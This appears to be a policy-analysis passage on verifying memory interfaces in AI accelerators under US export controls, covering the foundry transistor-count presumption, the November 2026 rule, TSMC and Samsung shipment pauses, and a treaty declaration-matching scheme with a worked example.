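Inspectors can learn which memory a processor uses without a microscope. GDDR7 and LPDDR5X chips usually sit on the circuit board with part numbers printed on them, so an inspector can open a server, read the part numbers and count the chips to find the memory type and approximate bandwidth. An X-ray can show HBM stacks inside the processor's package. A laboratory can run a test program to measure the bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 licensing rule requires that any laboratory performing the rule's checks have no financial interest in any party to the sale.

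Analysts need a microscope to find out whose PHY is on a chip. They remove the package and photograph the silicon, where PHYs usually appear as repeated blocks along the edges. They then strip away the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the images with a supplier's layout. A close match shows that the two layouts have a common origin. Analysts then have to check the supplier's records to find out whether the chip company had a licence.

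Inspectors can buy a chip, examine it under a microscope, and compare it with the layout of the supplier's memory controller or PHY. The supplier has to provide that layout, but the chip's designer and foundry do not have to cooperate, so microscopy is valuable against a country that refuses inspections. However, it is slow and expensive on advanced processes, and it happens only after the chips are made. It also fails if the owner keeps every chip in its own data centers.

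### The presumption for advanced chips

BIS chose a simpler test for foundries. Under its January 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company that exports a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or anything newer, has to presume that it is a data-center AI chip in the strictest category, 3A090.a. The company then has to meet all the licence requirements for such chips, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

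- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorized" because it is based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no Chinese parent and agrees to extra reporting.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS makes the same attestation.

BIS preferred the manufacturing process and the transistor count to a chip's stated performance because companies can verify them. The foundry knows which process it used. It estimates the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre. If that number is 100 million, a chip of 290 square millimetres counts as having 29 billion transistors, regardless of the actual number. The packager also matters because a customer could order several small chips and have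 someone else combine them in one package.

This estimate overcounts the transistors in memory interfaces, because a PHY has few transistors for its area but the formula treats it as densely packed. Adding 20 square millimetres of PHY to the chip above would raise its estimated count to 31 billion and put it over the limit. A larger interface therefore makes a chip more likely to need a licence under this rule, but less likely under a limit on performance density.

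Until 2027, the limit is 30 billion transistors for chips with or without HBM. It then rises to 35 billion for chips without HBM, and to 40 billion from 2029, but stays at 30 billion for chips with it. This is a reasonable way to focus on the most powerful chips, but it sets a higher limit for accelerators with GDDR7 or LPDDR5X, the chips that a control on interface designs would be meant to limit.

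### The November 2026 rule

Since 19 November 2026, designers from many countries can no longer rely on attestations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is mainly about Chinese companies renting AI chips in foreign data centers, also leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Whether a designer is affected depends on where it is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

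The South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) reports that the change affects designers from China, Russia and other countries of concern, as well as from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, splitting an AI design into chips that each fall below the transistor limit, and having South Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them.

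| Way to overcome the presumption | Chinese designers | Designers from the five added countries |
|---|---|---|
| BIS approves the designer | Never open | Still open |
| Foundry attests to the transistor count | Closed in November 2026 | Closed in November 2026 |
| Approved packager attests to the transistor count | Closed in November 2026 | Closed in November 2026 |

Designers in Taiwan and allied countries can still rely on approved or authorized status. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, after which applicants can count as authorized for 180 days.

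The new rule closes much of the gap that the August regulations left for unlisted Chinese companies. These companies can probably still license an American GDDR7 PHY for a TSMC process without government permission. But TSMC now needs a licence to send them the finished chips if the process is 16 nanometres or below, even if the chips are small and have no HBM.

TSMC reportedly responded at once by halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until customers obtained US licences, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on 20 November (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026). It would reportedly also limit Chinese designers, in general, to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the new rules. Another source said that some Chinese AI chip designers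 could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day before.

TSMC's guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Europe, Japan or the United States. These checks go further than anything PHY suppliers currently have to do.

*美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Samsung had paused some shipments to Chinese customers, who include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit Kunlun. The size of the pause is unknown. Phone chips now need licences as well. An industry source expected the US government to grant them, but warned that the wait could seriously disrupt production. *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (InternetUA, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC was also holding some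 orders from customers outside China while it checked them.

### Adding an interface check

A foundry could estimate a chip's memory bandwidth much as it estimates the transistor count. The foundry or packager normally receives a map of the chip's contact pads, so it could count the memory data pads and multiply by the PHY's highest speed per pad. By this method, a phone chip with two LPDDR5X blocks would have an estimated bandwidth of 77 gigabytes per second, and an accelerator with 32 blocks would have 1,229.

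The speed is harder to verify than the number of pins. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) notes that foundries can no longer rely on specifications from their customers, so they couldn't rely on a customer's stated speed either. The foundry could assume the highest speed that the memory standard allows unless the PHY's supplier confirmed a lower one. This would also give the foundry a reason to ask for the supplier's name and the licence number.

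TSMC already needs a licence for every chip it makes for Chinese designers on advanced processes, so an interface check would not stop any more of these chips. It could help BIS decide which licences to grant quickly. A score of 77 gigabytes per second is good evidence that a chip is for a phone, so BIS could approve the licence within days and spend its time on other applications.

The check could have more effect on older processes, which the presumption does not cover. A Chinese designer could have TSMC make small chips containing Innosilicon's 28-nanometre LPDDR5X interface, have SMIC make the processor, and join the two kinds of chip in China. The links between the chips would use extra power and might limit bandwidth. TSMC's checks on packaging companies might expose the plan, but a transistor count would not. A rule requiring foundries to report wide memory interfaces on any process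 would cover these chips.

The check would also be useful when applied to designers in countries that keep the attestation route, because a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors can still have a wide GDDR7 interface. BIS could add a bandwidth limit to the attestation and require designers to let the foundry examine the relevant part of the layout, regardless of their contracts.

### Declarations under a treaty

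Under an AI treaty, inspectors could go further by comparing what suppliers and foundries report. Suppliers would declare each licence, including the customer, memory type, process and number of chip designs it allows. They would also give inspectors a reference copy of the PHY layout. Foundries would declare every tape-out with a memory interface above the treaty's limit, including the designer, process, number of data pins and origin of the PHY.

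Part of this system already exists. Under the January 2025 rule, foundries report to BIS every quarter on authorized designers whose chips fall under 3A090.a, or are presumed to, including the product names and quantities sold. BIS gave this job to foundries because only a few can make such chips, and they can help check a much larger number of designers and packagers. A treaty could use the same quarterly schedule but would need reports before production, when inspectors could still stop a chip from being made.

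Suppose that in one year, suppliers declare licences that allow 50 tape-outs, and foundries declare 60 tape-outs with fast memory interfaces. Inspectors match the two lists by company, memory type and process.

| Foundries' declared tape-outs | Number | What inspectors find |
|---|---|---|
| Match a licence | 44 | No further action |
| Match no licence | 6 | 4 clerical errors, 2 violations |
| Declared as in-house designs | 10 | 9 genuine, 1 violation |
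| Total | 60 | 3 violations |

Of the 50 licensed tape-outs, 44 have a match and six do not. Subsidiaries ordered four of those six under different names, which also explains four of the six tape-outs without a licence. Inspectors compare the layouts of the other two tape-outs without a licence with the suppliers' reference copies. One contains a PHY with another customer's watermark, so someone has leaked it. The other comes from a company that licensed the PHY for one chip but used it in two.

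Two licences still have no tape-out. One customer has cancelled its project and the other is behind schedule. Inspectors would have to keep asking the second customer for updates, because an unused licence could also mean that the layout has gone to a foundry outside the treaty.

The ten in-house designs cannot be checked against licences because they have none. Comparing layouts shows that one of them uses a PHY that the company copied from a supplier and declared as its own. The other nine comply with a treaty that controls only licences, even if they are the most powerful chips on the list. Only a bandwidth limit on every tape-out would cover them.

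The comparison also misses any chip that is absent from both lists. Suppose five more chips use PHYs from a domestic licensor and come from a domestic foundry, and their government tells both companies to declare nothing. Innosilicon and SMIC could do this in China, and a company that designs and manufactures its own chips, as Intel does, could do it in the United States. The omissions would create no mismatch between the lists, so inspectors would have found only three of the eight violations and would have no reason to suspect the other five.

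Inspectors would need evidence from outside the declarations to find these chips. They could monitor the foundries directly, or buy finished products and check that each chip with a fast interface corresponds to a declared tape-out. If each of the five hidden chips had a 25% chance of ending up in their sample, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. But if the government kept all five in its own data centers, inspectors would have no chance of finding them this way.
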